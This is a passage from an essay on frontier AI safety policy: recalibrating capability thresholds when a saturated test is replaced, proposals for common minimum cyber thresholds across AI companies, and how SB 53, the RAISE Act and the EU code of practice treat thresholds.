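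There should be a rule for replacing tests, because a developer can change a threshold in practice without rewording it by choosing a new test with an easier pass mark. A saturated test doesn't always need replacing. If the pass mark is 60%, a model that scores 97% has clearly passed. Saturation becomes a problem when the pass mark is near the top of the scale, where a few careless errors can determine whether a model passes.

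Suppose a threshold is set at 90% on an old test of hacking skill, and the developer wants to use a harder one. It can run older models on both tests and look for the score on the new test that corresponds to 90% on the old one. These scores are invented:

| Reference model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 8% |
| B | 78% | 19% |
| C | 86% | 31% |
| D | 94% | 47% |

The old mark is halfway between the scores of models C and D, so the new mark should be halfway between their scores on the new test:

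*(31 + 47) / 2 = 39%*

A developer that kept 90% as its mark on the new test would have made the threshold much harder to cross without changing the number in its policy.

The 39% is only an estimate. If the old test has 100 tasks, a score near 90% could easily be off by six points. A score of 84% on the old test corresponds to about 28% on the new one, so a cautious developer would set the threshold at 28% until it had tested more reference models. For the first year, it could also run both tests and count a model as over the threshold if it reached the mark on either.

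The method works only if both tests measure the same ability. If another model scored 94% on the old test but 12% on the new one, the new test would probably require a skill that the old one left out. No mark on the new test would then match the old threshold, and the developer should announce a new threshold and justify it from the threat model. It should also set the new mark before it tests its next model, and keep the reference models available so that outsiders can repeat the comparison.

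### The case for common minimum thresholds

Careful rules within one company don't help if its competitors have no threshold for the same danger. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview became the first models to complete UK AISI's simulated network attack. This kind of ability met OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold because it had removed the category in version 3.0 of its policy two months earlier.

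Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing and later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among the decisions that show the company's commitment to safety. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetted access is much safer than public access, but stress that their calculation doesn't show how well any existing safeguards work.

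Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that would have prevented a public release, so the safeguards were in place only because the company chose them. A competitor with the same gap in its policy and more commercial pressure might have chosen differently.

A common minimum would close such gaps while leaving every company free to be stricter. Anterola and colleagues argue that it would also ease the pressure on careful companies, which now risk losing customers to competitors with weaker triggers. They think companies could agree on a minimum for cyberattacks at the level of OpenAI's High, because Google DeepMind's threshold describes roughly the same harm. They see no basis yet for a common version of OpenAI's Critical level, because the other two companies have no equivalent.

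The proposal sets several steps instead of one threshold. The lowest is completing the simulated attack. Higher steps cover finding unknown software flaws without help and breaking into well-defended targets. AI systems have already passed the step for finding flaws in open-source software, where one project reported 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. Breaking into well-defended targets is a separate step, so a model could pass either one without the other.

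A shared threshold also has drawbacks. If the number is wrong, every company uses the wrong number, and competitors must agree to change it. Companies may also treat the minimum as sufficient. These drawbacks are a reason to start with an early trigger, such as a completed attack that leads to a review, because a mistake there does less damage than a mistake in a rule that bans a release.

Outside evaluators could already run the attack test on every company's models. But nobody has the power to make companies take part or to verify whether their identity checks and monitoring keep attackers out.

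### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI specifies how capable a model has to be before its developer must act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, both define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws set that size at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers can use these figures to identify which harms to plan for.

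SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to follow the framework it wrote, but not for missing a standard shared with other companies. The content of that framework therefore matters a great deal.

Anthropic has a separate document for these laws, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and leaves the legal definitions to other documents. According to thezvi, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on Anthropic's internal use of models. If he is right, the promises a court could enforce are less demanding than the ones Anthropic advertises.

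The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about the form thresholds take. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities. At least one tier must be above what the model can do now, so a company has to describe the next threshold before reaching it. Anthropic's policy dropped a similar requirement for tests in March 2025. But the code lets companies choose the levels, so two signatories can set very different tiers.

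Amodei wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the general pace of progress. He thinks federal law should mostly set a minimum that states are free to exceed. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone can write requirements for these reports that a reluctant company couldn't game.

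The speed limit would be harder to game, because it doesn't depend on a capability test. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period and may lengthen it over time. Nobody has shown that either period is long enough to improve safety, but an auditor with access to the company's records could check compliance by comparing two dates.
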